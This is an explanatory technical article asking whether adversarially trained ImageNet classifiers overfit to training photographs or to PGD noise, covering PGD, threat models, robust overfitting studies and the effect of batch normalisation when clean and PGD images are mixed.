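# Do adversarially robust ImageNet models overfit to clean images or to the noise that PGD produces?

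## How adversarial training works and what overfitting could mean here

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool. A classifier that labels an ordinary photograph correctly will often mislabel it after someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small to notice, if they work out the changes from the classifier itself. Adversarial training generates such changes during training and trains the classifier to give the right answer despite them. It usually finds the changes with projected gradient descent (PGD).

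The resulting classifiers resist the kind of attack used in their training, but the reason is less clear. A classifier could have specialised in the photographs in its training set or in the noise that PGD produces. In either case, the usual tests would overstate how well it performs on other pictures and against other attacks.

### ImageNet and adversarial examples

The photographs come from ImageNet, the dataset used in an annual recognition contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The version in common use has 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds. The organisers searched for each class name on several image search engines, in several languages, and paid crowd workers to confirm that each picture contained the object. A manual check of 1,500 test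 images found five labelling errors. The organisers withhold the labels of the official test set, so researchers normally test on the validation photographs.

The validation photographs came through the same search engines and crowd workers as the training photographs. If the search engines favoured a certain kind of picture (boats on blue water, say), both sets have the same bias. The background leaves plenty of room for such a bias, since a single object covers only 35.8% of its image on average.

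*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image with a small, deliberately chosen change that alters a network's answer. The change is called a *perturbation*, and an image without one is a *clean image*. Adversarial examples often fooled other networks too, including ones trained on different images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted that on ImageNet, the eye could not tell them from the originals.

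### The objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters so as to lower its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a second optimisation inside that one. In the notation that Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) use in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, the goal is

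$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x_i, y_i)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; L(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$, $\delta$ the perturbation and $L$ the loss. The formula reads most easily from the inside out. The inner maximum is an attack: among all perturbations of size at most $\epsilon$, find the one that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training: choose parameters that keep even this worst loss low. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of photographs the algorithm finds perturbations that hurt the current network, adds them, and then makes an ordinary training update on the altered pictures. The product is a *robust model*. A network that trained on clean images alone is a *standard model*.

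Updating on the altered pictures might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the parameters do. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives the right direction for the update. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. But the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during their training runs, which supports the approach in practice.

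PGD does not appear in the formula. A network with a low value of this objective would withstand every perturbation in the permitted set, whatever algorithm found it. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses PGD to approximate it. A network could in principle do well against the perturbations PGD finds while still failing on others of the same size.

### One step of PGD

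PGD is a short loop.

1. Start from the clean image plus a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction in which a change to that value would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project: wherever the total change now exceeds the limit, pull it back to the limit.
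5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $\mathcal{S}$ for the permitted set of perturbations,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Suppose the limit is 4/255 for each pixel value and the step is 2/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the limit allows each one to move by four units. Here is one round for four values from the middle of an attack, with invented numbers:

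| | Value A | Value B | Value C | Value D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 120 | 64 | 200 | 254 |
| Perturbed image before the step | 123 | 63 | 196 | 254 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.80 | −0.02 | −0.30 | +0.50 |
| After a step of 2 | 125 | 61 | 194 | 256 |
| Total change from the clean image | +5 | −3 | −6 | +2 |
| Total change after projection | +4 | −3 | −4 | +2 |
| New image, kept between 0 and 255 | 124 | 61 | 196 | 255 |

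Value B moves as far as value A, although its gradient is forty times smaller, because only the gradient's sign counts. Values A and C overshoot the limit and come back to it. Value D stays within the limit but would be brighter than white, so it stops at 255.

The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single large step of this kind, from the clean image straight to the limit. PGD differs mainly in taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient at each one.

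### Norms, budgets and threat models

The example measures a perturbation by its largest single change, which is the *L-infinity norm*. The final changes are +4, −3, −4 and +1, so the L-infinity norm is 4/255. The *L2 norm* is the Euclidean length, about 6.5/255 for the same four numbers, and the *L1 norm* is the sum of the absolute changes, 12/255. The largest size that an attacker may use is the *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$. A norm and a budget together make up a *threat model*, the set of changes assumed to be available to an attacker. Under an L2 threat model, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is $\epsilon$, and single pixel values may still change a lot.

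These sets overlap far less than one might guess. An ImageNet picture at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A perturbation that moves all of them by 4/255 has an L2 norm of about 6.1 and an L1 norm of about 2,361, well above the limits of 2 and 75 that Singh and colleagues use for the L2 and L1 attacks in their tests. Conversely, an L1 limit of 75 allows an attack to turn 25 pixels from black to white, which moves each of their values about 64 times as far as 4/255. Training against faint noise spread over the whole picture therefore doesn't cover large changes to a few pixels, and the training objective doesn't guarantee robustness to them.

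### Measuring robustness

*Clean accuracy* is the share of clean test images that a model classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, defines *robust accuracy* as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Computing this exactly is infeasible for networks of any useful size, so researchers instead report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack at a particular budget. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may miss perturbations that would fool the model.

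How much a test overstates a model's robust accuracy depends on the attack. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs a fixed set of four attacks in sequence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and the last uses no gradients. For ImageNet, perturbations are limited to an L-infinity norm of 4/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack can be several points lower than under plain PGD. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a robust ResNet-101 at 46.5% under PGD with 100 steps and 42.2% under AutoAttack.

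### The photographs repeat and the noise does not

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, trained their robust models for 90 epochs, or passes through the training set, using a public code package from MadryLab. Their PGD altered each photograph in seven steps of size 0.5, with the total change limited to an L2 norm of 3. Over 90 epochs, each network trained on roughly 115 million altered pictures made from 1.28 million originals.

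PGD produces a new perturbation each time an image comes up in training, because it starts from a new random point and follows the gradients of a network that has changed since the last epoch. The starting point affects which perturbation PGD finds. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random points around the same image, on the small datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting perturbations were about as far apart as random points would be, although they raised the loss by nearly the same amount.

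The network has two kinds of regularity to exploit. The same photographs recur during training with the same labels, varied only a little by random cropping. The perturbations never recur exactly, but the same procedure generates them all, with a fixed norm, budget and number of steps. A network can specialise in the photographs, in the style of the noise, or in both. "Overfitting to clean images" is a slightly odd name for specialising in the photographs, since adversarial training in its plain form only shows the network perturbed versions of them.

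### What the model could have specialised in

The question in the title covers at least five separate possibilities, and each predicts something different.

| The model has specialised in | Prediction | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The training photographs themselves | Robust accuracy is much higher on training photographs than on new ones from the same source, and the gap widens with more epochs | Robust accuracy on both sets of photographs throughout a long training run |
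| Regularities of the dataset | Results on ImageNet's own test photographs look normal, but accuracy falls where the regularity no longer holds | Objects on swapped backgrounds, or photographs from another source |
| The PGD procedure | Accuracy is high under PGD and low under other attacks with the same norm and budget | Attacks with more steps, a different loss or no gradients |
| One norm or budget | Robustness holds for every attack inside the training limit and drops off outside it | Larger budgets, or L2 and L1 attacks on a model trained under L-infinity |
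| Small pixel noise in general | Robustness carries over to other norms and to random noise, but not to fog, distortion or changed content | Altered images in which the change is large-scale or plainly visible |

Memorising the training photographs is overfitting in the textbook sense. When it does harm, it appears as *robust overfitting*, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and reported it for ImageNet as well as smaller datasets. Memorisation can also be harmless. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer vision transformer can fit its training data completely, perturbations included, and still make few errors on attacked test data, provided the perturbations are small enough relative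 to the signal in the data. ImageNet models have many more layers than this toy network, but the proof does mean that a perfect score on the training photographs would not be enough to show harmful overfitting, and that accuracy on the test photographs has to be measured too.

Relying on a dataset's regularities is different from memorising its images, though the two are easy to confuse. A *spurious feature* is something that goes along with a class in the dataset without defining it, such as a typical background. A model that recognises ships by the water around them has not memorised any particular photograph, and it will do equally well on ImageNet's validation set, where ships are also on water. The problem therefore doesn't show up in the gap between training and test accuracy, and detecting it requires pictures that break the association.

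Adversarially trained networks have overfitted to an attack before. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with examples from the one-step fast gradient sign method. At larger budgets, those networks overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations that a single step produces and had no resistance to PGD. PGD's perturbations are much more varied, and Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients will find much worse ones, so a model robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. The conjecture covers only gradient-based attacks with the same norm and budget, so it gives no reason to expect robustness under other norms.

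Robustness to one threat model may not extend to another, which Singh and colleagues describe as a well-known problem. Tramèr and Boneh proved that some trade-off between robustness to different perturbation types is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting. Their experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10. An *unforeseen attack* is an attack of a kind not used in training. It need not involve a norm; for example, an attacker might choose where to place artificial snowflakes in an image.

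The broadest kind of specialisation would be in small pixel noise of any sort. A network could plausibly achieve this by smoothing its input in the first layers, which would remove fine noise from any source but not fog. Researchers usually check for this with *common corruptions*, which are non-adversarial kinds of damage such as noise, blur, fog or compression. The ImageNet-C dataset applies them to the validation photographs. Most are easy to see, and no attacker chooses them, so they measure average performance on damaged pictures, whereas PGD measures something close to the worst case.

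Another kind of experiment leaves the attack unchanged and alters the input before it reaches the classifier. Such changes, which include compression, resizing and denoising, are called *preprocessing*. Preprocessing meant to remove an adversarial perturbation is called *purification*, and it often uses a generative model or optimisation at test time. Cleaning the image could hurt a robust model that has come to depend on the noise from its training, but it should help or have little effect if the model has only learned to tolerate that noise.

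A model can overfit in several of these ways at once. It can memorise some photographs, rely on backgrounds for other classes and be robust only under the L-infinity norm. The explanations that involve noise are also nested, because a model robust only to PGD will fail against L1 attacks and fog too. A failure against fog therefore does little to identify which of the narrower explanations is right. Identifying it requires testing attacks that closely resemble PGD first, then less similar ones.

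A fall in accuracy is also weak evidence of overfitting by itself. Doubling the budget makes any attack stronger, and thick fog makes objects hard for people to see too. To count as overfitting, the fall must be larger than we would expect from a sensible comparison, perhaps with a standard model on the same images or a model trained against that attack.

### The lower clean accuracy of robust models

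Chen and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. The standard model classified 76.13% of the clean validation images correctly, and the adversarially trained model 57.90%. Under PGD, accuracy fell to 0.35% for the standard model and 36.11% for the adversarially trained one. The attack had the same settings as the PGD used in training, so this result shows that training improved accuracy against that attack, but it can't show whether the model overfit to PGD.

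The robust model misclassified 42.10% of images when they were clean and 63.89% under attack. An attack that raises the loss will rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one, so about two-thirds of the model's errors under attack were on images it already got wrong when clean. Much of its apparent vulnerability is therefore difficulty in recognising objects.

Suppose both models score 45% on a new test of foggy photographs. Their raw accuracy is the same, but the standard model has dropped 31 points from its clean accuracy and the robust model only 13, which makes the robust model look much more stable. However, the robust model had less accuracy to lose, and the clean images it classified correctly were probably the easy ones. Whether adversarial training appears to help against fog therefore depends on which comparison is used, and papers differ in their choice.

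Chen and colleagues deal with this by testing both networks only on altered versions of images that both had classified correctly when clean. For ResNet-50, that leaves 27,343 of the 50,000 images. Both models then start from 100% accuracy, but the selection keeps about 94% of the images that the robust model gets right and only about 72% of those that the standard model gets right. The images dropped from the standard model's set are mostly ones that were too hard for the robust model, so the remaining images are probably an easier sample of the standard model's successes than of the robust model's.

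A gap of 18 points is large by present standards. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench with the published accuracy of the same architectures after standard training. The robust models averaged 73.12% on clean images and 46.69% under AutoAttack, and their clean accuracy was 8.52 points lower than that of their standard counterparts. One model was more than 20 points behind, while another was 0.39 points ahead. For architectures in the torchvision library, Bunzel took the standard figures from the original training recipes rather than the later, improved ones, so some of the gaps may be too small. The strongest of the four models that Reznik and colleagues list, a large transformer called Swin-L, reaches 79.7% on clean images, which is better than the standard ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues started from. Comparing those two would show little about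 the effect of adversarial training, because their architectures differ.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that robust ImageNet models were less accurate than standard ones on ImageNet but often did better as a starting point for learning other tasks. Their lower clean accuracy therefore doesn't mean that they learned worse features in every respect. The result would be surprising if adversarial training had merely tied the models more closely to ImageNet's photographs.

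## Training for longer on the same photographs

Memorisation should get worse with each extra pass through the same data, so the obvious test for robust overfitting is to keep training. Rice, Wong and Kolter did this on ImageNet in 2020. Most later work on why robust overfitting happens used much smaller datasets, chiefly CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.

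### Continuing two released models

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* continued training two robust ResNet-50 networks that MadryLab had released. It kept MadryLab's settings but ran more epochs at lower learning rates. The learning rate sets the size of each parameter update, and training usually starts with a high rate and cuts it tenfold at one or two points.

One network had been trained against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255, using five PGD steps of 0.9/255. It had trained for at least one epoch at a learning rate of 0.001, but no logs were found for its training before that, so the length of that earlier training is unknown. Rice, Wong and Kolter continued training it without lowering the learning rate further. The other network had been trained against L2 attacks for 100 epochs at a rate of 0.1 and at least ten at 0.01. They continued training it and cut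 the rate to 0.001 at epoch 150. This network changed little until the cut.

The paper gives the L2 budget as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places. Only 3 makes sense for this training run, because PGD took seven steps of length 0.5, and a single step would use up nearly all of either smaller budget.

The extra training at first reduced the L-infinity model's robust error (100% minus its robust accuracy) from 66.4% to 62.7% at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network), but the error then rose steeply.

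| Test error | At the checkpoint with the lowest robust error | Mean of the last five epochs | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity model, attacked | 62.7% | 85.5% (± 8.9) | 22.8 |
| L-infinity model, clean | 37.0% | 50.5% (± 14.3) | 13.5 |
| L2 model, attacked | 63.0% | 94.8% (± 1.2) | 31.8 |
| L2 model, clean | 40.1% | 63.2% (± 6.8) | 23.1 |

The paper reports that robust error rose by an average of 22.8 and 31.8 percentage points from the best checkpoint to the mean of the last five epochs. The L-infinity increase is 19.1 points when measured from the model that MadryLab released. The best checkpoint is the one with the lowest of many noisy readings on the test photographs, which probably exaggerates the gap a little. Robust error varied by about nine points over the last five epochs, compared with 0.4 points in the same experiment on CIFAR-10.

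The ImageNet models' clean accuracy fell as well. The same happened in some runs on smaller datasets, such as L2 training on CIFAR-100, but with L-infinity PGD training on CIFAR-10, clean error dropped slightly (from 13.9% to 13.4%) while robust error rose. The ImageNet models also became less resistant to the attack, beyond their general loss of accuracy. An attack hardly ever corrects a wrong answer, so dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of correct answers that survive the attack. This share fell from about 59% to 29% for the L-infinity model and from about 62% to 14% for the L2 model.

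PGD attacked the test photographs in the same way as the training photographs, so a network that had specialised only in PGD noise in general would have coped with that noise on new photographs too. Rice, Wong and Kolter draw a similar contrast between robust overfitting and *catastrophic overfitting*, in which single-step training leaves a network open to stronger attacks. A stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting even on the training photographs, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on new ones. Robust overfitting also doesn't depend on PGD training. On CIFAR-10 it appeared with single-step training and with TRADES, a method that trains on clean images and penalises changes in the network's predictions under attack.

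### The photograph or the pair

The ImageNet experiment can't show exactly what the networks memorised. PGD computes each perturbation from the photograph and the current network, so changing the photograph also changes the noise. A network might have memorised that a particular photograph shows a beagle, whatever noise is added to it. Or it might have memorised how to resist the perturbations that PGD tends to find around that photograph. In either case, it would do well on attacked training photographs and badly on attacked test photographs. Telling the two apart would require changing either the photographs or the perturbations while holding the other fixed.

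Experiments on smaller datasets give partial evidence that networks memorize the photographs themselves. Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, ranked training images by the network's loss on the perturbed version, and separately by its loss on the clean original, which the network had never seen. The two rankings shared 90% of the images the network fitted most confidently. However, much of this overlap would exist even without memory for the photographs. PGD looks for the worst version of an image, so if that version has a low loss, the clean one almost certainly does too.

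Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) made a more direct attempt in *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*. They interrupted training on CIFAR-10 at epoch 100, just before robust overfitting normally starts, and picked out the images that the network already fitted well. Removing these images greatly reduced robust overfitting. When they removed only the perturbations and kept training on the clean photographs, robust overfitting remained severe. They conclude that the photographs are the source. I would be more cautious, because training on unperturbed photographs doesn't train a network to stay robust, and this alone could lower its robust accuracy.

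The result is consistent with models memorising the training photographs, but does not establish that they do. Yu and colleagues also found that the perturbations play a part. When they added a further perturbation to the training photographs and slowly raised its budget, test robustness fell much as it does in robust overfitting.

Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, saved a network at various points during adversarial training and used PGD to perturb every training and test picture against each saved copy. For each copy, they then trained a fresh network on the perturbed training pictures, without further attacks, and tested it on the perturbed test pictures. On a reduced ImageNet with ten broad classes and 5,000 training photographs in each, test error was 21.65% with perturbations from the 20th checkpoint and 38.52% with perturbations from the 60th. Robust overfitting appeared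 over the same period. On CIFAR-10, the error rose from 3.6% to 23.89%.

The fresh network started from random parameters, so the perturbed pictures must have become harder to learn from. Tian and Mao treat the perturbed training and test sets as samples from one distribution, but this is doubtful late in training, when the saved network fits the training photographs but not the test photographs. PGD is then likely to find different noise for each set, so a fresh network would train on one kind of noise and be tested on another. If this is right, the problem involves the combination of photograph and noise, not the photograph alone.

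*MultiRobustBench* (2023) also provides evidence against overfitting to the photographs. Its networks were trained against attacks limited by LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. After about 100 epochs, their robustness to those attacks began to fall, but their robustness to most other kinds of attack was highest at the last epoch. If the networks had been memorising photographs at the expense of recognising new ones, their robustness to all of the attacks should have fallen.

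### Hard labels, easy examples and too little data

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the training labels, which are normally *one-hot*, meaning they put all the probability on a single class. Some photographs lie close to the border between two classes, and the worst permitted perturbation moves them closer still. Full confidence in one class is the wrong target for these photographs, and the network can reach it only by memorising them.

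They offer two pieces of evidence, both from CIFAR-10. First, robust overfitting did not occur at small perturbation budgets, where one-hot labels remain reasonable. Second, when two networks were trained from different random starting points, the rankings of their losses on the images had a correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty lies in the images rather than in a particular network. The budget result has held up fairly well. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also found robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 to be mild at 2/255 and worse at larger budgets.

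Dong and colleagues then penalised the network for departing from a running average of its own earlier predictions, which discourages sudden increases in confidence. This cut the drop in robust accuracy between the best and final checkpoints from 7.72 points to 0.96. Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, only cut it to 4.80. The border cases may need much softer labels than the rest, or the running average may help for some other reason.

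Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion by removing training images from CIFAR-10. Robust overfitting disappeared when they removed the images with small losses, but continued as before when they removed those with large losses. Most of the harm came from images whose loss had become small only after the learning rate fell. On this account, the network becomes robust enough that PGD can no longer make these images difficult, and further training on them does damage.

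Tian and Mao say the two explanations appear to conflict. The explanations may partly describe the same images at different times, since a hard example has a small loss once the network has memorised it. But this can't fully resolve the conflict, because if it did, removing the large-loss images just before robust overfitting began should have prevented more of the overfitting than it did.

Lack of data is the simplest explanation for robust overfitting. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) added 500,000 classifier-labeled pictures to CIFAR-10, ten times the original number, and robust overfitting disappeared from their training curves. But *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) had found that, even with extra data, training on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered robust accuracy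 by 1.43 points. Extra data may therefore delay robust overfitting more than prevent it.

ImageNet has over a million training photographs but only about 1,280 per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10 and 500 in CIFAR-100. In the L-infinity experiments of Rice, Wong and Kolter, networks lost 14% of their best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 24% on CIFAR-100 and 61% on ImageNet. The number of photographs per class can't explain this order, since ImageNet has more per class than CIFAR-100 but had the larger loss, although the networks and training schedules also differed.

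### Stopping early and other remedies

The easiest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy peaks on held-out photographs. On CIFAR-10, Rice, Wong and Kolter held out 1,000 training images to do this and reached a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen using the test set. Early stopping alone also brought plain PGD training level with TRADES, which had seemed a large advance.

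This also matters for interpreting other ImageNet experiments. When Rice, Wong and Kolter trained MadryLab's released L-infinity model further, its robust accuracy rose by another 3.7 points. The released model may have other weaknesses, but it does not suffer from the late collapse in robust accuracy.

Other remedies did less well at first. On CIFAR-10, robust error at the end of training was 48.8% with cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, and 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images. Wider networks did better overall but still got worse late in training. Only early stopping combined with extra data, which had an error of 40.2%, clearly beat early stopping alone.

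Rebuffi and colleagues made data augmentation more effective by combining it with weight averaging, which replaces the final parameters with a running average over training. Averaging alone did not prevent the decline. With CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, the averaged network kept improving throughout training. Their best model reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data.

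Testing with PGD alone can also make a remedy for robust overfitting look better than it is. Yu, Han and colleagues scaled up the loss of images that the network already fitted well. Final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD rose from 44.43% to 56.87%, with almost no late decline. Under AutoAttack, however, it fell from 42.08% to 26.93%, which showed that the network had become much easier to fool. Their other method, which perturbs the network's parameters during training, improved both figures.

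Recent work on CIFAR-10 is divided on whether changing the training method reduces robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a reformulated version of adversarial training, BETA-AT, whose best and last checkpoints perform about equally well. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) updates fewer than 5% of the parameters of a pretrained transformer and credits its good results partly to reduced robust overfitting. But *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found that Muon, a newer algorithm for updating parameters, improves the early and middle stages of training but does not prevent the late decline, and it still recommends stopping early.

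### Long training runs in recent ImageNet models

Large ImageNet models can now be trained adversarially for a long time without obvious collapse. Three of the networks described by Reznik and colleagues were trained for 300 epochs, with a smoothly falling learning rate and stronger augmentation than in older recipes. One of them, ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network with 198 million parameters, correctly classifies 78.8% of clean images, 61.7% under 100-step PGD and 60.1% under AutoAttack. Singh and colleagues also report gains from 300-epoch training.

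A network that had overfit as badly as Rice, Wong and Kolter's models could not score nearly this well. But we can't tell from one score per network whether an earlier checkpoint would have done even better, or whether the developers had already selected the best one. The 2025 and 2026 experiments on robust overfitting described above used CIFAR-10, so the size of the effect in large ImageNet models is unclear. If the modern recipe does suppress it, augmentation is more likely to be the reason than the smoothly falling learning rate. Augmentation keeps the network from seeing the same photograph repeatedly in the same form, and a smoothly falling learning rate did not prevent robust overfitting on CIFAR-10.

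### When a perfect fit does no harm

Another reason long training might be safe is that, in theory, memorisation can be harmless. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* proves this for a very simple setting with two classes, where each image consists of a few patches. One patch holds the signal, a fixed vector $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$ depending on the class, and the others hold random noise unrelated to the class. The transformer has a single attention layer, which weighs the patches against one another, followed by a fixed linear layer.

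The attacker may change each patch by at most $\tau$. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the number of training images, and $\tau$ is small enough relative to the signal, then training drives the robust training loss close to zero, and with high probability

$$\text{robust test error} \;\le\; \exp\left(-C\, d\, \mathrm{SNR}^2 \left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|_2}\right)^2\right)$$

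$d$ is the number of values in a patch, $\|\mu\|_2$ is the length of the signal vector, and $C$ is a constant. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, $\|\mu\|_2/(\sigma_p\sqrt{d})$, where $\sigma_p$ is the spread of the noise. If $C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ equals 10, the bound is about 0.005% with no attack. An attack half as long as the signal vector raises it to 8%, and one four-fifths as long raises it to 67%, which guarantees very little.

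The theorem covers two ranges of the perturbation size $\tau$. When $\tau$ is small, the attention layer learns to pick out the signal, much as in clean training. When $\tau$ is moderate, the attack prevents this, so attention stays nearly uniform over the patches and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still generalise but needs a stronger signal or more data.

ImageNet is far outside these conditions. The proof requires $d$ to grow faster than the square of the number of training images. For ImageNet that square is more than a trillion, whereas a common vision transformer uses patches of 768 values. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact worst perturbation, which PGD only approximates. The experiments used synthetic data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In the theoretical model, every image carries an equally strong signal,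 so there are no borderline cases of the kind that Dong and colleagues blame for robust overfitting.

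## Mixing clean and PGD images in training

Rice, Wong and Kolter trained their networks only on perturbed photographs. Some versions of adversarial training also include the clean originals. On ImageNet, adding them can remove much of a network's robustness, as Xie and Yuille (2019) found in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* when they varied the share of clean images in the training data.

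### Removing the clean images

Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, for 110 epochs. They trained their baseline network on a clean and a PGD version of every image, weighting the two losses equally. They then kept all the PGD images and removed the clean ones a fifth at a time. PGD took 30 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, four times the RobustBench limit.

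Their PGD was *targeted*, meaning it picked a wrong class at random and pushed the image towards that class. Such an attack is easier to resist than one that succeeds with any wrong answer, because it is harder to make a beagle look like a space heater than like another hound. The accuracies below are therefore not comparable with AutoAttack results at 4/255.

| Share of clean images kept | Clean accuracy | Under 10 PGD steps | Under 100 steps | Under 2,000 steps |
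|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 39.6% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 40.3% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 40.2% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |

Removing all the clean images raised accuracy under the longest attack by 18.3 points, more than anything else Xie and Yuille tried on the baseline's training recipe. Accuracy didn't rise steadily as their share fell, and the network with 60% of the clean images did worst.

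The network trained without clean images was the worst of the six under a ten-step attack but the best under a 2,000-step attack. Between 500 and 2,000 steps, it lost only 0.4 points, while the baseline lost another 5.7 and might well have kept falling with more steps.

The difference was larger when training used shorter attacks. When Xie and Yuille trained with five PGD steps instead of 30, the network trained without clean images still got 35.9% right under the 2,000-step attack, while the mixed network fell from 41.5% under ten steps to 0.0% under 2,000. The mixed network had overfit to the PGD procedure. It withstood short PGD attacks but almost nothing stronger, even with the same norm and budget, and this would not have been visible in a ten-step test.

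Clean accuracy fell by almost 16 points as clean images were removed from training, so the result could be an ordinary trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Xie and Yuille suspected a more specific cause, a network component called batch normalisation.

### How batch normalisation works

Each layer of an image network computes many numbers, or *features*, from the layer before. One feature might respond to stripes, another to a patch of blue. If their sizes drift during training, later layers have to keep readjusting. *Batch normalisation* limits this by rescaling each feature across the batch of images that the network is processing:

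$$y = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $x$ is the feature's value for one image, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the batch. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$, so the feature can have a different range if that works better. At test time there may be no batch, so the layer uses running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from training.

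This assumes that one mean and one standard deviation describe the whole batch reasonably well. Suppose a feature takes the values 1 and 3 for two clean images and 6 and 10 for two PGD images. These numbers are invented, but Xie and Yuille found larger means and variances for PGD images.

| | Clean image 1 | Clean image 2 | PGD image 1 | PGD image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
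| Normalised within its own group | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Normalised over all four images | −1.2 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +1.5 |

The clean images have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the PGD images have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. Over all four images, the mean is 5, which falls between the two groups, and the standard deviation is 3.4, which is too large for either group. After shared normalisation, both clean values are negative. Many networks then set negative values to zero, which would erase the difference between the two clean images.

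The scale and shift can correct this for only one group. A scale of 3.4 and a shift of 3 return the clean values to −1 and +1 but move the PGD values to 4 and 8.

### The two-domain hypothesis

Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and adversarial images come from "two different domains", meaning distributions with different statistics. Part of their evidence came from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, in which Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) plotted features from inside a ResNet-50. For a clean photograph of a digital clock, these features were active mostly near the clock, but after a PGD attack they were active all over the picture. Other researchers had also built classifiers that could tell adversarial images from clean ones.

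Xie and Yuille tested whether shared averages were the problem by giving the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for PGD images, and sharing every other layer. With the PGD set, the network scored 38.3% under the 2,000-step attack, nearly as much as the network trained on PGD images alone. With the clean set, it scored 79.3% on clean images, slightly more than a standard model. The same filters therefore served both kinds of image, and the choice of normalisation layers determined which kind the network handled well.

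They also replaced batch normalisation with *group normalisation*, which computes its averages within a single image and so never mixes clean and PGD images. This network needed no switch. It scored 39.0% under the long attack and 67.5% on clean images, five points more than the network trained on PGD images alone.

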